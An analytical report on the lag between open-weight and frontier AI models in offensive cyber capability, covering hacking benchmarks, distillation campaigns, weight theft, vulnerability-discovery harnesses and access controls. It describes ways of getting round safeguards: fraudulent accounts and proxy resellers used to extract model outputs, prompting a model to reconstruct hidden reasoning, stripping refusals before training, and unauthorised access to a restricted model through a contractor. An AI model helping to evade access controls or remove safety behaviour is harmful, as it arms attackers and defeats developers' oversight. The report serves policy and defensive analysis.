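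Tests by CAISI, the American institute, show more clearly where GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview differ. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores for several American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. On a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 per cent and Mythos Preview 65.6 per cent. ExploitBench covers 41 V8 flaws and awards credit for each of 16 capabilities on the way to a complete exploit, from reproducing the crash to running the attacker's own code. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 per cent. The standard error is about one point, so chance can't explain the gap.

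OpenAI matched Mythos Preview at hacking puzzles within 16 days, but GPT-5.5 did not match it at building exploits. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic was most concerned about the ability to build exploits.

### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, with open weights on June 16. CAISI judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, before the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, well under half of Mythos Preview's score.

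GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview, at least in Anthropic's own tests. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. These figures count only complete exploits, so they aren't comparable with CAISI's scores, which give credit for partial progress. On another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 per cent of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

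Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai and used the findings to argue that governments should test GLM-5.3's successors independently. A high score for a Chinese model that anyone can download supports that argument, but it is also awkward for Anthropic because it suggests that withholding Mythos Preview from the public kept this part of its ability from spreading for less than five months. As a partial check, CAISI's September 17 assessment put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier on a combination of hacking tests. Four months before GLM-5.3's launch was mid-April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

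Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside the model. In one experiment, GLM-5.3 found previously unknown browser flaws and combined them into a working exploit over a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash chained two publicly known flaws, one of them a recent Chrome vulnerability, after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of its own work. This cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These are single cases, and we don't know how many similar attempts failed, but they show that the benchmark result carries over to real software.

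Irregular's tests suggest that GLM-5.3 is further behind than CAISI estimated. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* compares this with nine of ten for GPT-6 Astra, in a test with different scenarios. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is near the start of that progression, it is about eight months behind at carrying out multi-stage attacks, twice CAISI's figure.

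Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically on cyber tasks, so its arrival is weaker evidence about general training than GPT-5.5's. Without that cyber training, t₃ might have come later.

### Estimates of the open-weight lag

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, gives the best-known estimate of the gap, four to seven months. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and looked for closed models that performed about as well. The models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI also ran them on The Last Ones with a limit of 100 million tokens.

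The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports on a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks, which estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, but on a general index of ability rather than a test of hacking.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Compared with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
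| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | open models generally | closed models generally | 5.7 months |
| CAISI, in Kumari | GLM-5.3 | US frontier, including restricted models | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | best open models since January | best closed models | 4 months |

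The choice of tasks explains much of the spread. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 on short tasks, and on the range it followed the same path until it stalled at step 11. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. DeepSeek V4-Pro did even worse on the range, falling below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models of its time. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the range must therefore be longer than AISI's headline figure.

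The token budget also affects how capable a model appears. Lyptus measured the length of task a model can handle, in human working time, and found that GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million. A test with a small budget can therefore hide the advantage of a model that makes good use of more tokens. AISI checked for this on its short tasks and found that the open models it tested still matched the same closed models at 50 million tokens.

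An attacker is limited by money rather than tokens, which favours open models. AISI estimates that a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of reference model, though this is harder to see in the numbers. AISI and CAISI start from an open model and find the earlier closed model it matches. In June, GLM-5.2 matched a February model, which gives a lag of four months. Nobody could infer from this how long Mythos Preview would stay ahead, because no open model had reached its level. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the April jumps. If the frontier jumps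 ahead while open models keep improving at their old pace, the lag measured this way stays small at first and grows only later. GLM-5.3 made this less of a concern for exploit building, but Irregular's results suggest that it is still a concern for longer attacks.

Despite these differences, the lag seems to have shrunk. AISI, which used its own evaluations in both periods, had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

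On November 9, Wired reported research by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, that seemed to show open models were even closer. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes two simulated company networks, one that the model could enter through a public website and a harder one in which it had to break into one company to reach another. A restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, achieved about 81 per cent of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download achieved 73 per cent. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

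We can't convert this result into a lag in months, because Vals compared two current models instead of finding an older one that DeepSeek matches. Counting objectives also makes the models look closer than they may be in a real attack, because an intruder who achieves 21 of 31 objectives may still not reach the company they were after.

### Whether every frontier model has the ability

Early results fit poorly with the idea that hacking ability comes with general skill, in which case Google, Meta and xAI should have it too. Epoch AI collected scores on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks. Mythos Preview finished 29.2 per cent of its runs and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 finished 16.6 per cent, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored zero. Muse Spark came out the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and scored almost the same as Opus 4.6 on Epoch's general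 index, so it was not a weak model overall. However, a model that fails only at the last step of each attack could also score zero.

Later models from the same companies do well at finding and fixing flaws. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) has 60 tasks in which the model must write an input that crashes a program, without any description of the bug, and 56 in which it must repair a flaw. On November 5, models from seven developers were within seven percentage points of each other: GPT-6 Sol scored 78.0 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 77.9, Moonshot's Kimi K3 75.2, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 73.7, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max 72.7, GLM-5.3 72.1 and xAI's Grok 4.5 71.0.

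The ranking is unreliable because Vals counts refusals as failures. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model in Irregular's tests, scored 41.1 per cent, far below GPT-6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4 per cent in one configuration and 74.6 per cent in another. A high score shows only that a model is good at reproducing and repairing crashes.

A test using flaws planted in web applications had similar results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli firm A Security ran seven models from Google, xAI, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai in its own system of four cooperating agents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run, and GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86 per cent. Each application had only 14 flaws, so the difference is one flaw. The agents also started with a list of leads, which made the search easier,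 and A Security's system may have compensated for some of the differences between models.

Kimi K3 shows that a model can do well on such tests and still lack a lot of ability. NIST reports that when AISI and CAISI tested it in July, it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But it never managed to run its own code on any of the 41 flaws, while the best models did so on 20 of them on average. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and four publicly released closed models had also completed it by then. Models from more than one or two developers can therefore break into a small, badly defended network, even if most of them fail more often than they succeed.

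There is little public evidence on how well the current models from Google, Meta and xAI can build exploits or attack networks. Their scores at finding flaws suggest that they probably have part of the ability, but Kimi K3 shows why we can't infer the rest. This makes t₂ hard to estimate, since a developer that has published no results on exploit building or network attacks may already have reached the level.

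### Reasons to think the lead is larger

Epoch AI argues that people who saw GPT-5.5 as Mythos Preview's equal relied on tests that had become too easy to tell the two apart. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, including newer ones on which models could still score higher, into one index of hacking ability. The April version of Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

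The difference between the two models equals four or five months of ordinary progress, although OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days later. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the difference could be much smaller. The index mostly measures exploit building, and Epoch found no comparable lead in finding flaws. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other models may therefore have been close to its level at finding flaws before Anthropic announced it, in which case restricting it delayed the spread of that skill very little.

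Open models may also look better on public tests than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI found a similar pattern for GLM-5.2, which trailed Mythos Preview by 14 points on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, but by 38 on CAISI's private programming test. Doubling CAISI's estimate of GLM-5.3's lag would give eight months, which happens to match the comparison to GPT-5.2. The correction applies less to AISI's figure, since AISI used its own tasks.

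Familiar code distorts the tests in another way. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which could reveal what had changed. Irregular saw closed models do this too, so it inflates scores for both kinds of model and doesn't clearly make open models look closer to closed ones than they are.

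Other errors make open models look weaker than they are. *How far behind are open models* notes that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the original. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, as a determined attacker would, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

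AISI's newest range makes the lead look larger again. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated research company with a separate workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and automated defences on its machines. Unlike The Last Ones, the range has no deliberate route to the target. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A network configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and no human defenders were watching, so a real company with a security team would be harder to attack.

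Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months that he attributed to AISI. But the three models in the new results all come from OpenAI, and AISI's published lag is based on short tasks and undefended networks. GLM-5.2 was further behind on the network than on the short tasks, so open models may take longer than six months to catch up at breaking into a hardened network.

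## What passes between developers

Z.ai had time to take something from an American lab before it published GLM-5.3, so t₃, the date the ability reached an open-weight model, may not depend only on how fast other developers train. If Z.ai did take something, tighter control of that lab could have delayed t₃, and guarding a single developer would have some value even though others can train strong models themselves. A rival can take a model's answers, its parameters, the software built around it, or what the lab's staff know, and the lab controls some of these much better than others.

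### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Suppose a developer wants its student to get better at repairing software. It collects thousands of broken programs, sends them to the teacher and asks for a diagnosis and a fix. It stores each reply, including the commands the teacher ran. Then it runs each program's tests and trains the student only on the replies whose fixes passed.

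Training on the remaining replies works much like pretraining. The student sees the request *x* and the reply so far, and gives a probability to each possible next token. The developer adjusts the student's parameters θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the token the teacher wrote at position *t*. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.3 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.5, it adds only 0.7. After millions of replies, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written in a similar situation.

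A developer can also use the teacher to support reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which provided scores for the student's attempts. Other distillers have a teacher write tens of thousands of practice tasks. A student that practises and is rewarded for success can overtake its teacher, which is unlikely if it only imitates.

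Distillation works best for abilities that the teacher model's replies display, such as how to search a large codebase or when to run a test. It transfers reasoning less easily if the developer hides the teacher's reasoning steps. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek worked around this by asking Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer.

A student model trained on a teacher model's replies can't copy an ability that never appears in them. If the teacher refuses to write exploits, for example, the student has no exploits to learn from. Long tasks are also hard to learn this way, because the student makes mistakes that the teacher didn't make and then has no example of how to recover.

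Most safeguards do not carry over when a model is distilled. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without the associated protections. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, but the technical point is sound. A filter that runs on the developer's servers is separate from the model, so distillation does not copy it, and a distiller can delete any refusals from the model's replies before training on them.

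### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI complained first, telling the House Select Committee on China in a February memo that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

On February 23, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). By September it had accused seven labs. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Xiaomi and Zhipu (now Z.ai) among them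 and puts one Alibaba campaign at 151 million exchanges, as does Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*.

| Accused developer | Exchanges alleged | Abilities sought | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, answers that avoid censored topics | Anthropic |
| Moonshot, February | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, vision | Anthropic |
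| MiniMax, February | over 13 million | agentic coding and tool use | Anthropic |
| Alibaba, June | 28 million | not stated | Ofonagoro |
| Alibaba, September | 151 million | step-by-step reasoning | ClawBeat |

Hacking isn't among the abilities listed, but Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its skills in coding, reasoning and tool use. A lab that copied only those skills might therefore still move closer to that hacking ability.

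Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the accused labs allegedly bought access from proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses and request metadata, and that in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

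The accused labs have said very little. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three labs named in February had responded publicly by publication, and that DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's memo either. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation.

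Tian is right that distillation is common, as Anthropic itself says. But that doesn't answer Anthropic's complaint, which is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attribution because the logs belong to Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. The National Security Agency and other US agencies later made similar charges in a September 8 advisory, accusing six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026).

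### How much distillation contributes

Anthropic claims that the accused labs' advances depend "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It uses this claim to defend US chip controls, arguing that people are wrong to conclude from fast Chinese progress that the controls have failed. EconoTimes points out that the disclosures do not quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector. A proper estimate would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the copied replies and one without, and only the accused labs could run that comparison.

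Assuming an average reply of 2,000 tokens (Anthropic gives no length), the stated volumes mean DeepSeek would have collected about 0.3 billion tokens and Alibaba's larger campaign about 300 billion. Alibaba's total would be about 2 per cent of the roughly 15 trillion tokens developers use to pretrain a large model. But this comparison understates the value of the replies, because distillers use them late in training, when datasets are far smaller and quality matters more.

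Alibaba's alleged volume of exchanges is about a thousand times DeepSeek's, so distillation can hardly explain both companies' progress to the same degree. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges seem too few to account for much of its progress, unless it chose them very well or took far more from OpenAI.

The finished models' abilities also suggest that a developer's own security training contributes more to exploit building than distillation does. Kimi K3 did well on popular benchmarks but never completed an exploit on ExploitBench, so if Moonshot did distil Claude heavily, exploit building did not transfer with the other skills. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which had dedicated cyber training, came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. However, K3 and GLM-5.3 differ in many other ways. Distillation may also have helped Z.ai sooner reach the point where cyber training was effective.

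Labs that copy another model's replies apparently find them worth a lot of effort. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. So each public release from a leading lab also gives distillers a better model to copy.

### Distilling a model the public cannot use

Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public, so a distiller would have needed a partner's account, a stolen access key or copies of a partner's conversations. ClawBeat mentions illegally obtained keys and user transcripts that labs bought from resellers. But millions of repetitive requests from a short list of vetted organisations would be easy to notice, so withholding a model probably prevents others from distilling it on a large scale.

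According to Chen and Zhang, Anthropic argued in a letter seen by Reuters that distillation helps China reach Mythos Preview's capabilities sooner. But the 151 million reported exchanges were with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which anyone outside the restricted regions could buy.

Imitating those public siblings could teach a model a lot about programming but little about building exploits. Opus 4.6 rarely produced a working exploit, and it never took full control of a program in the Anthropic test where GLM-5.3 sometimes did. Z.ai therefore can't have got that ability by imitating Opus 4.6 alone. The rest could have come from Z.ai's own cyber training or from a better teacher model such as GPT-5.5, which had been on sale since April.

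Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, is the hardest case for the restriction because its safeguards should let ordinary programming questions through. If hacking ability comes mainly from skill in coding and reasoning, a developer distilling Fable 5 can get much of what they need from its harmless answers and add security exercises afterwards. Safeguards that stop every would-be hacker could therefore still do little to stop hacking ability from spreading through distillation.

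It is not known whether Z.ai used Fable 5. The model was on sale briefly before the June order and again from the start of July, about six weeks before GLM-5.3 launched. MiniMax's quick switch suggests that a lab could have collected its replies in that time, but the lab would have had to train on them quickly.

Anthropic says it has built classifiers to detect distillation and tightened its account checks, and that it is developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training. These measures may make Claude harder to copy, but they don't protect other developers' models. Anthropic's industry partners saw some of the same actors on their own platforms, so a distiller that Anthropic blocks can turn to another developer's model.

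### Theft of weights

Unlike a distiller, a thief who copies a model's weights (its learned parameters) also gets any capabilities added by dedicated security training, and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Withholding the model from customers does not protect against this theft, because the weights file exists as soon as training ends.

The research organisation RAND published the best-known study of model weight theft, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in 2024. It lists 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five levels of security. The lowest stops amateurs, and the highest is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Its recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely guarded systems, giving fewer employees access to the weights, and preparing for insiders who turn against the company.

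The best-known leak of a model's weights happened in early 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA where anybody could download them, about a week after Meta had shared the model with approved researchers. A customer who only queries a model over the internet never receives its weights, and so could not leak them.

The accusations against Chinese labs in 2026 concern copied answers. The scale of the copying is weak evidence that those labs did not have the weights, because a developer with Claude's weights could have run Claude on its own computers without paying for 20,000 accounts or revealing its interest. It is not evidence about whether intelligence services have the weights, since they would have good reason to keep a theft quiet.

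One lab's precautions can do more against theft than against any other channel, because the lab runs the systems that hold its weights. But once several labs have the capability, a thief can choose between them. Suppose, for illustration, that each lab has a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others. With one lab, the yearly risk that the capability escapes is 5 per cent. With five labs, it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Making one of the five perfectly secure would lower this only to about 19 per cent. Similar starting figures give the same pattern.

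### Staff and published methods

An engineer who leaves a lab knows which training methods worked and which failed. A competitor who hires that person may avoid months of wasted experiments. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a rival. A lab can sue over stolen documents or code and limit how much any one employee knows, but employees who leave still remember what they learned.

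Prosecutors can act when someone takes files. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while building ties with Chinese technology companies. The files described infrastructure and did not include model weights. Google had lost control of the files years before the conviction.

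A lab has more control over what it publishes. Anthropic published only a few lines on how it trained Mythos Preview, and they would not help a competitor much. Its technical account was more useful because it explained how the researchers set up their search for zero-days.

If one lab keeps its methods secret, others can still publish theirs. When DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it described the reinforcement learning used to train the model, and any developer could adapt the method. Academic researchers also publish, and much of their recent work on AI and hacking concerns harnesses.

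### The harness

A harness spreads separately from the model it runs. Publishing a better harness can increase the capabilities of models that people have already downloaded, without any new training.

Capable harnesses existed before the models of 2026. Meserole recalls that in 2025 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found 15 zero-days with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which are far weaker than Mythos Preview. Google's Big Sleep, which gives a model a code browser, a debugger and an isolated place to run programs, had found about 20 by that summer.

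Riegler and colleagues tried to measure how much of such a result is due to the harness. They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws, each of a different type, and added harmless code that looked dangerous. Their model had 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. In the full pipeline, several copies of the model read the source code with help from a tool that matches suspicious text patterns. The pipeline then fed the program altered versions of handwritten inputs and used AddressSanitizer to catch memory errors. The full pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

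They then removed the handwritten inputs, the pattern matching and a step that corrected the model's labels. Without these, the model found none of the nine flaws by crash verification, which required it to write an input that crashed the program. By a looser standard, citing a source line that contained a planted flaw, it found two and correctly named the type of only one.

The researchers warn that they had tuned the pipeline to this target over five versions, so its nine-out-of-nine score doesn't show how well it would work on other software. They rely instead on the gap between the two configurations. That gap is real, but it is less alarming given which components found the flaws. Pattern matching and the handwritten inputs accounted for seven of the nine, and another component had already found the only one credited to the model. The experiment shows that conventional tools can find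 simple planted flaws almost unaided, but not that a harness can turn a weak model into a strong hacker, and the model doesn't deserve credit for the pipeline's score.

AgentFlow is better evidence for that. *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) introduced the system, which automatically writes a harness, runs it, uses the results to find out what went wrong, and revises the prompts, tools or division of labour between agents. Riegler and colleagues cite the paper's comparison of publicly ranked harnesses on 89 general computer tasks, where pass rates ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent with the same model.

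The low end of that range must come from quite poor harnesses. Wizwand's *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17* (2026) lists scores for the same test, and the top ten harnesses running Claude Opus 4.6 score between 65.6 and 84.3 per cent. Someone who picks a good existing harness therefore has less than 20 points to gain. Despite the list's title, the tasks were general, so the range doesn't measure hacking ability.

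Aktagon's *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), a summary of the AgentFlow paper, breaks down how the system raised a harness from 35.2 to 84.3 per cent. Repairs to tools and coordination added 28.8 points, specialist agents and better retries added 15.8, and running agents in parallel and merging their answers added 4.5. So most of the gain came from fixing problems that had stopped the model from using skills it already had.

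AgentFlow, using Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, also found ten previously unknown flaws in Chrome. Two were critical and let an attacker escape the browser's protective sandbox. The search ran on 192 graphics processors for seven days, or about 32,000 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, that would cost roughly $65,000, which is affordable for a criminal group but probably not for a hobbyist.

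A harness built for one kind of target can perform much better than a general one. *ChainAgent* (2026) describes a harness that finds flaws in websites written in PHP and works out how an attacker could combine them. Using DeepSeek V4-Flash, it found 136 flaws, while Codex, OpenAI's general coding harness, found 58 with the same model. When working out how to combine flaws, Codex recovered only 13 per cent of the steps that lead to an attacker's goal, even with the stronger GPT-5.4.

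Other results suggest a smaller effect. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites earlier research in which changing the harness barely affected pass rates but changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. For an attacker with a fixed budget, using fewer tokens could matter as much as having a better model. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark, which implies that the models were fairly close.

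The choice of model still matters with every harness so far. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) tested models on flaws in complex software such as browser engines, and left the open-weight models out of one comparison because they had solved too few tasks. A harness can help a model use its skills fully, or do some of the work with conventional tools, but the model still has to understand the code on hard targets.

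### Whether the typical attacker can build one

Riegler and colleagues consider an objection that is compatible with all their results. Their pipeline took months of work, expert knowledge of software flaws, and enough care to notice that an early version was scoring 100 per cent by reading the answers in the program's comments. Most attackers have none of this. If the small model finds nothing by itself, keeping frontier models away from these attackers leaves them with very little.

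They reply that policy on offensive AI targets state-aligned groups and organised criminals, who can build their own harnesses, and that a harness becomes a commodity once someone publishes it.

The first half of the reply is too hasty, because policymakers also worry about unskilled attackers. Meserole told the House subcommittee that relatively unsophisticated criminals had begun to profit from hacking with AI. Restricting the best models hinders these people, at least for a while. The second half is stronger. An unskilled attacker can download a harness without understanding it, and AgentFlow suggests that software can do much of the work of designing one.

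A published harness still has to suit the attacker's model and target. *Finding the Right Fit* mentions a training method that improved one model by 22.6 points in the Codex harness but by only 0.6 in the harness its developer had made for it, presumably because the model had much more to learn about the unfamiliar harness. Closing a gap like that takes retraining. An unskilled attacker is unlikely to manage this, but anyone who does can share the retrained model.

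Better harnesses also make it harder for a lab to decide whether to release a model. Riegler and colleagues point out that a developer's own tests give only a lower bound on what the model can do, because somebody else may build a better harness later. They concede that this is the best argument for restricting access, since a lab that can't predict what others will get out of its model has good reason to hold it back. If the lab releases the weights, it can't recall the copies when a better harness appears.

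## What one developer's access controls can hold back

As long as a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, it can decide who uses the model and for what. It can keep the model for internal use, or it can choose its customers, check their identities, block some requests and log the rest. Each control stops a different group of people, but the controls also make the model somewhat harder for legitimate users to use.

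### Withholding a model and choosing partners

The simplest control is not to sell the model at all. This prevents outsiders from misusing it, jailbreaking it or distilling it through a customer account. But it denies everyone the model's ordinary uses and does nothing to prepare defenders for a rival's release. It also earns the developer no money, which is a strong reason to end the restriction. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had delayed Astra because of its hacking ability. OpenAI now offers the same model with its standard safeguards.

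Anthropic shared Mythos Preview from the start, but only through Project Glasswing. It named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report within 90 days on what it learned.

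The choice of partners makes sense because a fix to Linux or a major browser protects everyone who installs it, so a few dozen organisations can improve much of the world's software. But the launch partners also included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, while their smaller competitors did not have access to the model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new centre of power in the industry, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

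In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members. More partners can fix more software, but each one brings employees, contractors and accounts through which access might leak. If each organisation independently has a 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent, with 50 organisations and about 87 per cent with 200.

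Outsiders may have gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that a small group reached the model on April 7 through a contractor's environment. According to Fortune (2026), which relayed Bloomberg's reporting, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group still had access in late April but had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed in a statement that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor, but did not confirm that the access had occurred. The company said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

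If the reports are right, the group used the model without stealing its weights. That is a serious failure for a programme based on choosing users, but the developer can cut off this kind of access once it finds the route, which it can't do with a stolen copy of the weights.

### Differential access

Glasswing resembles the strictest form of differential access, a strategy of shaping who gets a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. The developer first measures what its model can do and chooses a defensive goal, such as fewer flaws in widely used open-source libraries. It then selects defenders based on how much other people depend on them and how securely they can use the model.

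The developer restricts access more tightly as the risk rises. It promotes low-risk capabilities widely, perhaps by releasing the weights or subsidising defenders who would not otherwise use these capabilities. For medium-risk capabilities, it checks users' identities and controls which functions each user can reach. It denies access to the most dangerous capabilities by default, with exceptions for a few defenders. In an extreme version, a government or developer would keep the model to itself and carry out simulated attacks for organisations that ask for them. A power company could then learn its weaknesses without access to the model.

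The main argument for limiting early access to defenders is that attackers will eventually get similar capabilities from open models, by theft or through their own development. A developer that refuses everyone would then leave defenders exposed. The argument holds even if the restriction is temporary, as long as defenders get the capability first and use it.

The two criteria for choosing defenders can conflict. Many people depend on a regional hospital, but it may have nobody who can run a hacking model safely, while a large bank is important and has the staff. Giving access to the organisations best able to handle it therefore tends to favour those that already have good defences. Security firms can pass on some of the benefit by using the model on a hospital's behalf, if the developer allows it.

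### Identity checks and tiers

OpenAI's Daybreak programme sorts security professionals into tiers. In May, according to CyberScoop, it offered GPT-5.5 for general use, gave verified defenders a version with fewer restrictions, and provided the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing. In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for advanced vulnerability research.

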